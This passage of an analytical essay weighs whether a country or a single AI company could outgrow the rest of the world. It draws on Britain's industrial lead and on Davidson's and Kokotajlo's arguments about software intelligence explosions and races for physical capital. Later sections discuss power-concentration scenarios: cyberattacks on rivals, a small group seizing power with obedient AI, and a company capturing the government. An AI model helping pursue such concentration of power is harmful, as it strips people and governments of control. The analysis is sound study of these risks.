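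The best models haven't become cheap in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced tests required more costly models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed almost no trend for the top models. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

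The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job, since models differ in how many tokens they use. *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026) tried to measure the price of completed tasks but did not establish whether it had risen or fallen. Its token counts all dated from July or August 2026, so it had to assume that each model had used the same number in earlier months. Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison used token counts from both dates it compared, but it covered only one test and two models.

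Computing was also scarce in 2026, at least for the leading AI companies. Anthropic paid extra for short-term deals, which it would hardly have done if suitable computers had been idle. Its commitments of $70 billion over the next twelve months would pay for 700,000 full-time workers at $50 an hour, far more than any AI company employs but a small fraction of the world's workforce. Getting more computing takes time because suppliers have to make the chips, build the data centres and find power for them.

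At the frontier, then, AI in 2026 looked more like Shulman and Sandberg's early arrival than their late one, especially for long programming projects, research and other hard tasks that use many tokens. A company that reaches a new ability of this kind can't offer it cheaply to everyone at once, and rivals can see it while it is still expensive. Their problem is getting enough computers. Salamon (2011) had reported that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, in which case ample hardware might already exist when human-level AI was ready.

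Computing was already cheap enough to run AI on a huge scale for routine work such as drafting letters, translating or answering simple questions. But several companies sold models that could do this work, so no first mover was alone in benefiting from cheap computing.

An overhang could still appear inside an AI company, because the computers that train a model can also run it. If a company trains a model on 50 trillion tokens in 100 days, its computers process 500 billion tokens a day. If they could generate tokens as quickly as they process them in training, they could run about 58,000 copies of the finished model, each writing 100 tokens a second around the clock. This would matter most for AI research, where the company could use the copies without waiting for customers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such progress in AI research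 wouldn't require new chips either.

A learning method that needed far less text could create a much larger overhang, because the project that found it would already have data centres built for a far more wasteful method. It could use them to teach its AI many jobs at once. But its largest rivals would have similar data centres, so they would need only the new method to do the same.

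## Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution

Britain was the first country to move from hand production to factories and steam power, a change that historians usually date from about 1760 to 1840. In the late eighteenth century, its rivals in France, the Low Countries and the German states had money and skilled craftsmen, but they didn't yet know how to build and run the new machines. They were in a similar position to an AI company that has data centres but an outdated learning method.

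British growth was fast only by the standards of the time. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, income per head grew by 0.13% a year in the centuries before 1700 and by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. Income per head would take about 530 years to double at the earlier rate and about 145 at the later one.

### Britain's share of the world economy

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated the output of many countries over the past two thousand years in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*. Dividing his figures for the United Kingdom by his world totals gives these shares:

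| Period | Share at the start | Share at the end | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1500–1700 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 2.5-fold rise |
| 1700–1820 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 1.8-fold rise |
| 1820–1870 | 5.2% | 9.1% | 1.7-fold rise |
| 1870–1913 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 9% fall |

Britain did much better in manufacturing, where most of the new machines were. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts its share of world manufacturing at 1.9% in 1750, 4.3% in 1800, 19.9% in 1860 and 22.9% in 1880. By 1900 it had fallen to 18.5%, and the United States was ahead with 23.6%. Figures from Fordham University show that Germany had also passed Britain by 1913, with 17.7% of world industrial production to Britain's 14%.

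At its peak, Britain, the first industrial country, made nearly a quarter of all manufactured goods worldwide but less than a tenth of the world's total output. Most people elsewhere still worked in farming, and Britain had only about 2.5% of the world's population.

Britain's lead in income per head over its closest rivals was also modest. In Maddison's estimates, the Dutch were still slightly richer than the British in 1820. By 1870, income per head in Britain was about 30% higher than in the United States, 70% higher than in France, 75% higher than in Germany and six times as high as in China. In 1913, the United States was 8% ahead of Britain, and Britain's lead over Germany had shrunk to 35%.

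### Did Britain's share rise eightfold?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) states that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and uses this to suggest how far an AI leader's share might rise. According to a footnote, Britain's share was 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900.

The multiple is about right for those four centuries, but most of them came before the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share had already risen 2.5-fold by 1700, more than a decade before anyone used a steam engine to pump out a mine. It rose about threefold from 1700 to 1870, which covers the whole Industrial Revolution and more.

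The starting figure is also uncertain, because records from 1500 are sparse. If Britain's true share then was 1.5% instead of 1.1%, the rise to 1870 would be only sixfold.

About half of the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output, in proportional terms, came from population. Maddison's estimates imply that between 1500 and 1870, Britain's share of the world's people grew 2.7-fold and its income per head grew 2.9-fold relative to the world average, which multiply to about eight. An AI company could expand its workforce without waiting for new generations to grow up.

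Conquest overseas didn't add directly to the British figure, because Maddison's United Kingdom includes Ireland but none of the overseas colonies. Adding India would raise the 1870 share from 9% to 21%. The combined share was also 21% in 1820, because India's share fell over that period by about as much as Britain's rose.

The indirect contribution is much harder to measure. India was a large market for British cloth, and colonies supplied sugar and other goods that Britain would have struggled to produce at home. Enslaved people in the American South grew much of the raw cotton Britain used, long after the United States had become independent. Economic historians still disagree about how much Britain's growth depended on empire and slavery.

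### The bans on emigration and exports

Britain tried to stop its knowledge from leaving. An act of 1719 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and workers who ignored an order to return could lose their right to inherit property in Britain. Parliament banned exports of cotton and linen machinery in 1774, then extended the ban in 1781 to cover models and drawings.

Samuel Slater got around these laws by memorising what he needed. He had worked for more than six years at a cotton mill in Derbyshire under a former partner of Richard Arkwright, who had made water-powered cotton spinning a commercial success. In 1789, aged 21, Slater sailed to New York without any drawings.

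Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought some spinning machines, but they didn't work properly. Slater offered to build better ones for a share of the business. He and several local craftsmen had them running by December 1790. Brown had money and a site, and the craftsmen could work wood and iron, so they needed only one person with the missing knowledge.

The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825. Parliament had legalised their emigration in 1824. It began to license some machinery exports in 1825 and ended the export ban in 1843. Cotton manufacturers had wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell to them. A country that leads in AI could face the same conflict between companies that sell AI and companies that use it to compete with foreign firms.

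### How long Britain's lead lasted

Britain's lead in a single technology was often between five and twenty years. Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. A German merchant copied it near Düsseldorf in about 1784, and Slater's spinning machines started running in Rhode Island in 1790, so Britain led Germany by about 13 years and the United States by 19.

Britain opened its first public steam railway in 1825, and the United States had one by 1830. Germany couldn't yet build its own locomotives, so it opened its first steam railway in 1835 with a locomotive bought from England and an English driver.

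Steam pumping reached continental Europe quickly but took much longer to cross the Atlantic. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from an English mine in 1712. Engineers had built one near Liège by about 1720, but the first in North America didn't start until 1755.

One copied mill or engine doesn't make an industrial economy, however, and catching up across a whole industry took much longer. Germany produced 157 million tonnes of coal a year in 1900–04, according to Fordham University's figures, about as much as Britain had produced 20 years earlier. France produced 33 million tonnes, which Britain had already passed 60 years earlier. (These totals include lignite, a poorer fuel that Germany used heavily, so they make Germany look closer to Britain than it was.)

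Paul Bairoch estimated each country's manufacturing output per person, using an index in which Britain's level in 1900 is 100. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reprints his figures, with a warning that they are far from perfect. The last column below, calculated from his figures, shows how long before 1913 Britain had reached each country's 1913 level.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 | How far behind Britain in 1913 |
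| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 | – |
| United States | 9 | 21 | 126 | Ahead |
| Belgium | 10 | 28 | 88 | About 30 years |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 | About 35 years |
| France | 9 | 20 | 59 | About 55 years |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 | About 100 years |
| China | 6 | 4 | 3 | Below Britain's level in 1750 |
| India | 6 | 3 | 2 | Below Britain's level in 1750 |

Being several decades behind Britain did little harm while Britain grew slowly. If two countries follow the same path 50 years apart and grow at 0.48% a year, the follower is about 21% poorer. At 2% a year, it is 63% poorer.

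British growth reached about 2% a year in the two decades before 1873, then fell to about 1%, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*. By then Britain's closest rivals were growing faster.

In 1870, American industry was already 50% more productive per worker than British industry, though Britain still had the higher income per head. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, America and Germany later overtook Britain mainly because people left farms and services improved, and much less because of any change in relative manufacturing productivity. Britain's early lead in the original technology therefore couldn't keep it ahead in income.

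### Why some countries caught up and others fell behind

Besides a description of the machines, rivals needed mechanics to repair them, coal or water to power them, and enough customers to keep them busy. Belgium had coal, ironworkers and an old textile industry. When William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building spinning machines there in 1799, plenty of people could use them and learn to make more. This ability to adopt new machines resembles what Cohen and Levinthal later called absorptive capacity.

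Governments in the United States and several German states helped industry by building railways, expanding schooling and using tariffs to protect new factories from British competition. France followed many of the same policies but had less cheap coal, and a country couldn't copy coal deposits as it could the design of a spinning machine.

Where wages were very low, a labour-saving machine was often not worth buying. A spinning machine that replaced ten workers might pay for itself in two years if each earned a pound a week, but would take ten years if each earned a fifth as much. Poor countries therefore had less reason to adopt British machines and less opportunity to learn from using them.

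Those countries still had to compete with machine-made goods. Cheap British yarn and cloth put many Indian spinners and weavers out of work, and the British authorities in India didn't give them the tariff protection that American manufacturers had. South Asia's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5% in 1750 to 1.7% in 1900, and China's fell from 32.8% to 6.2%. Bairoch's figures also show manufacturing per person falling in both India and China, so their shares didn't shrink only because Britain grew faster.

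Poor countries as a group started to close the gap only in the twentieth century. *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* finds that manufacturing per head tended to grow faster in less industrialised countries between 1920 and 1990. This catch-up began about 150 years after Arkwright's first mill opened.

### The White House on a second Great Divergence

Historians call this widening gap between industrial countries and the rest the Great Divergence, a term Kenneth Pomeranz popularized in his 2000 book of that name. In January 2026 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a Council of Economic Advisers paper on whether AI could cause a second divergence.

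The paper was written by advisers to President Trump, who say his administration is "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance". Its last part promotes his policies on AI, energy, tax and regulation, so the paper is partly an argument for a government programme. Most of its figures on AI, however, come from outside organisations.

Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) described the paper's main aim as documenting the divide between rich countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that might fall behind. But the paper doesn't forecast how far incomes will diverge. The outside estimates it collects of how much AI will raise output range from about 1% to more than 45%. The paper also largely leaves out AI that could do all human tasks, which is the kind most likely to give one project an overwhelming lead.

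They instead compare countries on investment, performance and use. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures make the American lead look larger than it is, because the Chinese government was expected to spend another $56 billion in 2025. Adding the two Chinese figures cuts the ratio from twelve to one to less than two to one, though they are for different years and the American figure leaves out public spending.

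The United States also had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, in a dataset that covered only 10% to 20% of the total. The gap in model performance was much smaller. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and Microsoft estimated that Israel, the last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the American frontier. Slater's machines started 19 years after Arkwright's, but each month of delay matters more when a technology improves as quickly as AI does.

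The first Great Divergence separated countries that used the new machines from those that didn't, regardless of who had invented them. Belgium, for example, became rich mostly by using British methods. The figures on use are therefore the most relevant ones in the paper, and they don't suggest an American monopoly. The United States accounted for 19% of ChatGPT traffic. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. These figures are better evidence that the poorest countries could fall behind than that one country will dominate.

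American policy combines the two approaches Britain tried. The administration seeks dominance partly by exporting AI technology, as Britain did with its machinery after 1843. But the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which is closer to Britain's 1774 ban. Chips are harder to copy from memory than spinning machines were, so the American restrictions may last longer.

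### From a country to a single project

Britain's many competing firms passed most of the gains on to their customers. Arkwright became very rich, but in 1785 a court cancelled his main patent, and other manufacturers could then use his machines without paying him. The price of a pound of fine cotton yarn fell from 38 shillings in 1786 to less than 7 shillings in 1807. Foreign buyers also benefited, because Britain exported much of its cotton.

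Samuel Crompton invented a better spinning machine, the mule, in 1779 but didn't patent it. Parliament gave him £5,000 in 1812, about a quarter of a penny for each of the more than four million mule spindles then in British mills.

Even an inventor with a strong patent had to share the gains with customers. James Watt, whose patent lasted until 1800, and his partner Matthew Boulton charged many mine owners a third of what the owners saved on coal by replacing an older engine with one of Watt's. That share was still far above Nordhaus's average for modern innovators.

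A single AI project could avoid some of this competition. If Arkwright had owned every cotton mill in Britain, he could have limited production to keep the price of yarn high, and only foreign rivals would have tried to hire his staff. A project that did as well as all of Britain at its peak would produce 9% of world output, which is enormous for one company but far from a majority.

The project's knowledge might also be easier to steal. Slater could take only what he remembered, and he needed about a year to turn it into working machines. Someone who copied a finished AI model's weights would have all its skills and could use them as soon as they had enough computers.

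A British company did gain power over an economy larger than Britain's, but not through industrial technology. The East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, took control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765, before Arkwright opened his first mill. It had help from Indian bankers, soldiers and allies. By 1820 it dominated most of India, whose output was three times Britain's. After a large rebellion in 1857, the British government took over the company's territories and army.

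## Could one country, or one company, outgrow the rest of the world?

Britain produced about 9% of world output at its peak, and its share then fell as other countries caught up. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a country that leads in AI might gain a much larger share. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* he asks whether such a country could produce more than 99% of world output just by growing faster than everyone else. It might then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

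Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a single company is less likely to succeed, though he still finds the idea "strikingly plausible". He calls the analysis speculative, and it considers only economics, leaving military questions aside.

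### Why accelerating growth favours the larger economy

Countries have recently grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, doubling their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size stays the same. For example, if one produces 60 and the other 40, and both grow by 3% a year, each will be about 19 times as large after a century, and the first will still be 1.5 times the size of the second.

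Davidson expects superexponential growth once AI and robots can do all human work. Today, a country that doubles its output can double its machines but not its workforce. If it could build AI and robot workers, it could use the extra output to build more of them, and they would produce still more. That alone would only keep growth steady, but a larger workforce would also make discoveries faster, so each doubling of output would come sooner than the last. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

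He illustrates the argument with a formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy 1.5 times as large grows 1.5 times as fast. With k at 0.001, the two economies in the example start out growing at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
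| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 2.25 |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 6 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 13.5 |

By year 16 the larger economy has 93% of the total. Eight months later, the formula gives it infinite output. That can't happen, so growth would have to slow before then.

The smaller economy takes eight years and four months to reach 60, then repeats the larger one's history with that same delay. The lead in years stays the same, but the larger economy adds more and more output in that time. Under the formula, the ratio of the larger economy to the smaller is always 1 plus the larger one's growth rate multiplied by its lead in years. In year 16 the growth rate is 1.5, so the ratio is 1 + 1.5 × 8.33, or 13.5.

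So the leader needs extremely fast growth to dominate. Davidson suggests that output would have to double every couple of years. At today's 3% growth, he reasons, a country with a 50% larger economy is about 14 years ahead. If output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other country's.

But this works only if the two-year pace lasts for all 14 years. If the leader instead follows Davidson's formula from a starting rate of 3%, it is only about seven times as large when its output begins to double every two years. It doesn't reach 99% of the total until its output doubles about every six weeks. Davidson thinks such speeds are possible eventually, because he expects that AI workers and physical infrastructure could both double in weeks at the limits of technology.

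### Trade, and the need for a majority

The formula treats each economy as closed. When countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, their bloc of 75% would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies.

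He doubts that the United States could gain a majority by bargaining. If it refused to trade, its share would shrink towards zero, so it has little to threaten the others with. It also hasn't gained a majority through trade in the past hundred years.

Davidson says a bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already has more than half of world output. His figures add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. A bloc with such a small majority would also take a very long time to pull far ahead. With k at 0.001 and world output starting at 100, a bloc that starts with 70% of output reaches 90% when its output is doubling every 20 months. If it starts with 60%, it reaches 90% when its output is doubling every nine months, and if it starts with 50.5%, only when its output is doubling every 13 days.

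Davidson thinks the United States alone might pass 50% of world output. He applies Britain's supposed eightfold rise to America. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. Multiplying American output by eight makes the ratio 8 to 3, so the American share would be just over 70%. The same calculation takes China from 20% to two thirds.

The premise is weak because the eightfold rise took four centuries. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's output rose about 3.4-fold relative to the rest of the world. The same relative rise would give the United States 53% of world output, only a slim majority, and would leave China short of a majority at 46%.

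Even the lower multiple may not apply to AI. Britain tripled its share while selling to the other 97% of the world economy, whereas a country that starts with a quarter has far fewer foreign customers for its size. AI could raise the leader's share by more than steam power did, but Britain's history gives little reason to expect that share to reach 70%.

### What the leader would lose without foreign suppliers

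No country can make everything it needs. For example, the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips. If trade stopped, American companies would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before they could make more of those chips.

Davidson replies that the leader might accept the loss. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its former level. A leader with 60% of the world economy would still have 60% of what was left. It would return to its old level of output in about 19 months if output doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. The threat of ending trade might be enough to persuade other countries to accept a deal that let the leader keep pulling ahead. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, which Davidson finds especially plausible.

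However, this assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level and everyone else lost less than half of theirs, the leader would no longer have a majority. The others might well lose less if they kept ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

### Diffusion, and where the factories are

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, but he is also least certain about it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that already existed.

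He expects AI to be hard to contain too, since rivals can train on its outputs and take robots or chips apart. OpenAI published a graph with its first reasoning model, o1, showing how performance improved with more computing, and he thinks even that made similar models much easier to build.

He also expects diffusion because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. AI can supply plans and advice, but it needs people, machines and raw materials to carry them out. American AI systems might therefore show German workers how to use their existing factories to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there.

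A single American company selling the AI could charge enough to take most of the gain, but if several competed for German customers, the German firms might keep most of it. Either way, the new technology would be in Germany, where local engineers could study it.

This point also weakens Davidson's projection of a 70% American share. Output counts towards the country where production happens, so robots built in German factories would raise German output, and the German government could tax them. American companies might buy the factories, which would give Americans a large share of the world's income, but production would still happen abroad. The United States could have nearly all the best AI and still produce well under half of world output.

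To prevent diffusion, a government would have to ban many profitable sales. An American firm that sells a robot to a German one profits from the sale and has little reason to care that Germany learns something about building robots. Only the government would have a reason to stop the sale. A ban would make the United States poorer at first, and American AI companies could lose customers to Chinese ones. It would also conflict with the value many Americans place on freedom and prosperity.

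Davidson sees two ways it might happen anyway. A small group might seize power with the help of obedient AI systems and then block trade, or the United States and its allies might cut off authoritarian countries by extending their controls on AI chips.

By 2026 Washington had begun to limit foreign access to AI models as well as chips, though its reasons were security and scarce computing power. Leicht recounts in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Anthropic's first customer list for its Mythos model, in April, included no firm or government outside the United States. The government objected when the company planned to widen access. An executive order later gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. In a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, the administration also used export controls that effectively cut off global access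 to another model, Claude Fable 5.

So a government effort of the kind Davidson describes no longer looks far-fetched. But by late May, the result was a two-month head start for a few American firms. Under Davidson's formula, even a whole economy with a two-month lead would have to double its output every five days to reach 90% of world output.

Leicht thinks such delays could still compound. Followers are finding it harder to afford enough computing, and Chinese firms seem to be giving up on releasing their models openly. He expects countries without frontier AI to keep getting richer but steadily lose influence.

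### Kokotajlo's objection that people copy at human speed

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a comment on Davidson's essay that diffusion would be far too slow to help followers. He leads the team that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Rodriguez and Cox report that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

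Leaks, spying and reverse engineering are limited by how fast people can work. If AI let China develop technology at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a Chinese product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AI systems did all the research, because there would be no human researchers to recruit.

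Davidson replied that a faster economy would also ship and sell its products faster. More importantly, he expected the engineers copying those products to have AI too. He saw no reason why AI that made designing something from scratch 100 times faster would speed up copying by less, since a copier starts with more clues.

Kokotajlo and Davidson turned out to be imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed other countries could buy it or had AI that was only somewhat worse.

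In the Nelson–Phelps model, the gap depends on how much the follower speeds up relative to the leader. In the earlier example, the follower settled at 80% of the leader's level, and it would stay there if both sped up a hundredfold. If only the leader sped up, the follower would fall to about 4%. If the follower's copying sped up tenfold while the leader sped up a hundredfold, the follower would settle at 29%, still far behind.

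The two then came somewhat closer to agreeing. Davidson accepted that in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might amount to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each smarter and thinking four times as fast. In that case, a German company using six-month-old Chinese AI might be too slow to catch up.

But he expected software progress to slow eventually, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If most of the new factories had yet to be built by then, the followers would still have time to catch up. And an American company that sold AI to everyone might be happy to sell it to German firms that were copying other American products.

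Kokotajlo thought the factories would come sooner. He expected the leader to own more than half of the capital that mattered for further growth by the time followers had similar AI. He thought even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson remained less certain, even about the United States.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI progressed fairly gradually. He later found a reason why short leads tend to disappear, and wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

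If a project has 90 secret ideas and its rivals discover 30 a year, it is three years ahead. If the rivals start to discover 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

Outgrowing the rest of the world is hard if most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which help everyone equally. Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two cars with the same strong wind behind them. He guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically important research might still get far enough ahead. In his exchange with Davidson, he was imagining a leader whose own AI systems did nearly all of its research, so shared discoveries would be much less of an obstacle.

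### Whether the winners would split up

Davidson also considers whether outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. After seven rounds, only two people would be left. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first group of 51.

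He gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some would take the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might let them make a binding promise never to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the winning group together without giving any smaller group a similar reason to leave. And if the winner were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

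The last reply works only as long as the government is stronger than the people who own the AI. A government that depended on one company for its computing, weapons and tax revenue might not be able to stop that company from outgrowing the rest of the country.

### Resources in space

An economy that grows very fast will eventually reach the limits of technology and slow down, and the countries behind it can then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could stay ahead by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous and lasting advantage.

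Claiming resources in space doesn't necessarily increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw the danger and claimed their own. Its share would rise only if arriving first let it take nearly everything. Davidson thinks that is plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. If a country already had 90% of world output, though, claiming 90% of the resources in space would be enough to make its lead permanent.

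Even then, a large economy might not give whoever controls it power over a country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that a big enough lead in technology might eventually let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

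### How a company might monopolise frontier AI

A company starts with a much smaller share of the world economy than a country does. The company Davidson imagines therefore has to become the only one with the most advanced AI, then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (such as factories, machines and buildings) before a rival catches up.

The monopoly could begin with a software intelligence explosion. In a March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson explain how one could happen.

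In a simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to make the AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. Further improvements are harder to find, so the next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers can write in a month and a half. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting faster, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if nothing slowed it down.

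If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down. The second doubling takes three months and the third takes four and a half.

Suppose a rival starts three months after the company. In the explosive case, a little over seven months after the company began, its AI is 256 times as efficient as at the start and the rival's is four times as efficient, so the company is ahead by a factor of 64. If progress fizzles, it is ahead by a factor of only two.

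Eth and Davidson measure the strength of the feedback by r, the number of times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Data on image recognition give a central estimate of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4, while data on computer chess give 0.8. After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, they guess that r is between 1 and 4.

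The main weakness is that the data come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. Some of the apparent progress from research may have come from running more and larger experiments, and a company with a fixed number of computers couldn't count on that. Training each new model may also take months. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around both limits, for example by learning more from small experiments.

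According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson's best guess in March 2025 was that a software feedback loop would fit about three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year. A three-month lead would then equal nine months of progress at the old pace, or two and a half years in the ten-year case.

The explosion alone wouldn't create a lasting monopoly, because a rival could go through its own three months later. Davidson suggests the leading company could use its temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI computing. Its better products would attract investors, and its better software would let it earn more from each chip than a rival. It might also lobby for rules that favoured it, or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks.

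### The race to acquire physical capital

If the monopoly held, the company would control nearly all of the world's capacity for mental work but own only a tiny part of its physical capital. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at $400 trillion, about four times yearly world output. Even if the company spent $1 trillion a year, it couldn't buy more capital than everyone else had. To overtake them, it would need robots and factories that could build more robots and factories.

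Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months before a rival has comparable AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion everyone else holds. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
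| 1 month | $512 trillion | Under 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson estimates a doubling time of about one year for the period just after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would have roughly 0.4% of the world's capital when its monopoly ended. The $400 trillion figure for the world's capital is also low for 2026. World output was about $128 trillion that year, and four times that is $512 trillion, so even doubling every month would only bring the company level. Everyone else's capital would probably grow during the nine months too.

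Davidson bases the one-year figure on *The Industrial Explosion*, which estimates how quickly robot factories could copy themselves with current physical technology if AI did all the mental work. For comparison, the world's number of robots most recently took six years to double. AI might also raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, before robots replaced them.

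Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure by a different method. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He found that it could double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation. Binder had commented on Davidson's essay before publication, so the two estimates may not be fully independent. Both also describe what would be possible with free labour, without estimating how likely anyone is to have it.

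Davidson later added a correction to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He had used the doubling time of physical capital just after the company reached human-level AI. He now thinks he should use the doubling time just after the software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far more capable and would have had longer to experiment with robots. The company has until the rival's own software progress has also run its course to get ahead in physical capital, because only then will the rival have comparable AI. Davidson therefore thinks it more plausible than he first did that capital would double fast enough.

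The doubling time might also fall during the race. If it began at 2.4 months and halved with every three doublings, the company would still complete nine doublings in about nine months.

In the discussion of his essay, Davidson suggested that a more plausible company might have $250 billion of capital and a six-month lead. To pass $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double about every 17 days on average. Judging by the economics alone, he still thought the company would probably fall short.

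The AI company might also have to share its gains with existing firms. Suppose its AI could help ASML design much better chip-making machines. ASML could demand a large part of the profit, because it could instead wait six months and work with the AI company's rival. Kokotajlo thought the AI company could avoid this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that building the machines without ASML would take many months, which the AI company couldn't spare.

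One advantage a company has over a country is that it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals, whereas American firms compete to sell technology abroad even when this reduces America's lead. Davidson therefore thinks the spread of technology to rivals would be less of a problem for a company, assuming one firm could coordinate so much work.

### Whether a government would let it happen

The company would have to operate in some country's territory, where it would need workers, land, electricity and permits. Davidson thinks that country's government would have very strong security reasons to intervene, since factories that can build robots could also build weapons. He expects the company to resist by lobbying, suing and making the government depend on its services.

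Even if everything went to plan for the company, the government would have some time to act. After six months of monthly doubling, the company would have $64 trillion of capital, about 14% of the combined total. It wouldn't pass everyone else combined until the ninth month. But a government that waited until month six for clear evidence would have less than three months left, which is little time to pass a new law or bring an antitrust case.

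The American government could act faster than that. Leicht notes that it could tax or expropriate AI companies, or ban automation outright. It restricted Mythos and Fable 5 within months of each other, over cybersecurity and access to computing, when no AI company was close to owning a large part of the world's factories.

Kokotajlo doubts that the company would have to defeat the government. In his review, he imagines a corporation gaining control of it through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism, along with "maybe some skullduggery". In the discussion with Davidson, he suggested that the leading company could persuade the government to combine all American AI projects to beat China, and then make sure that its own models and managers ran the combined project. The government's intervention would then give the company its rivals' computers.

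## A simulation of two rival economies

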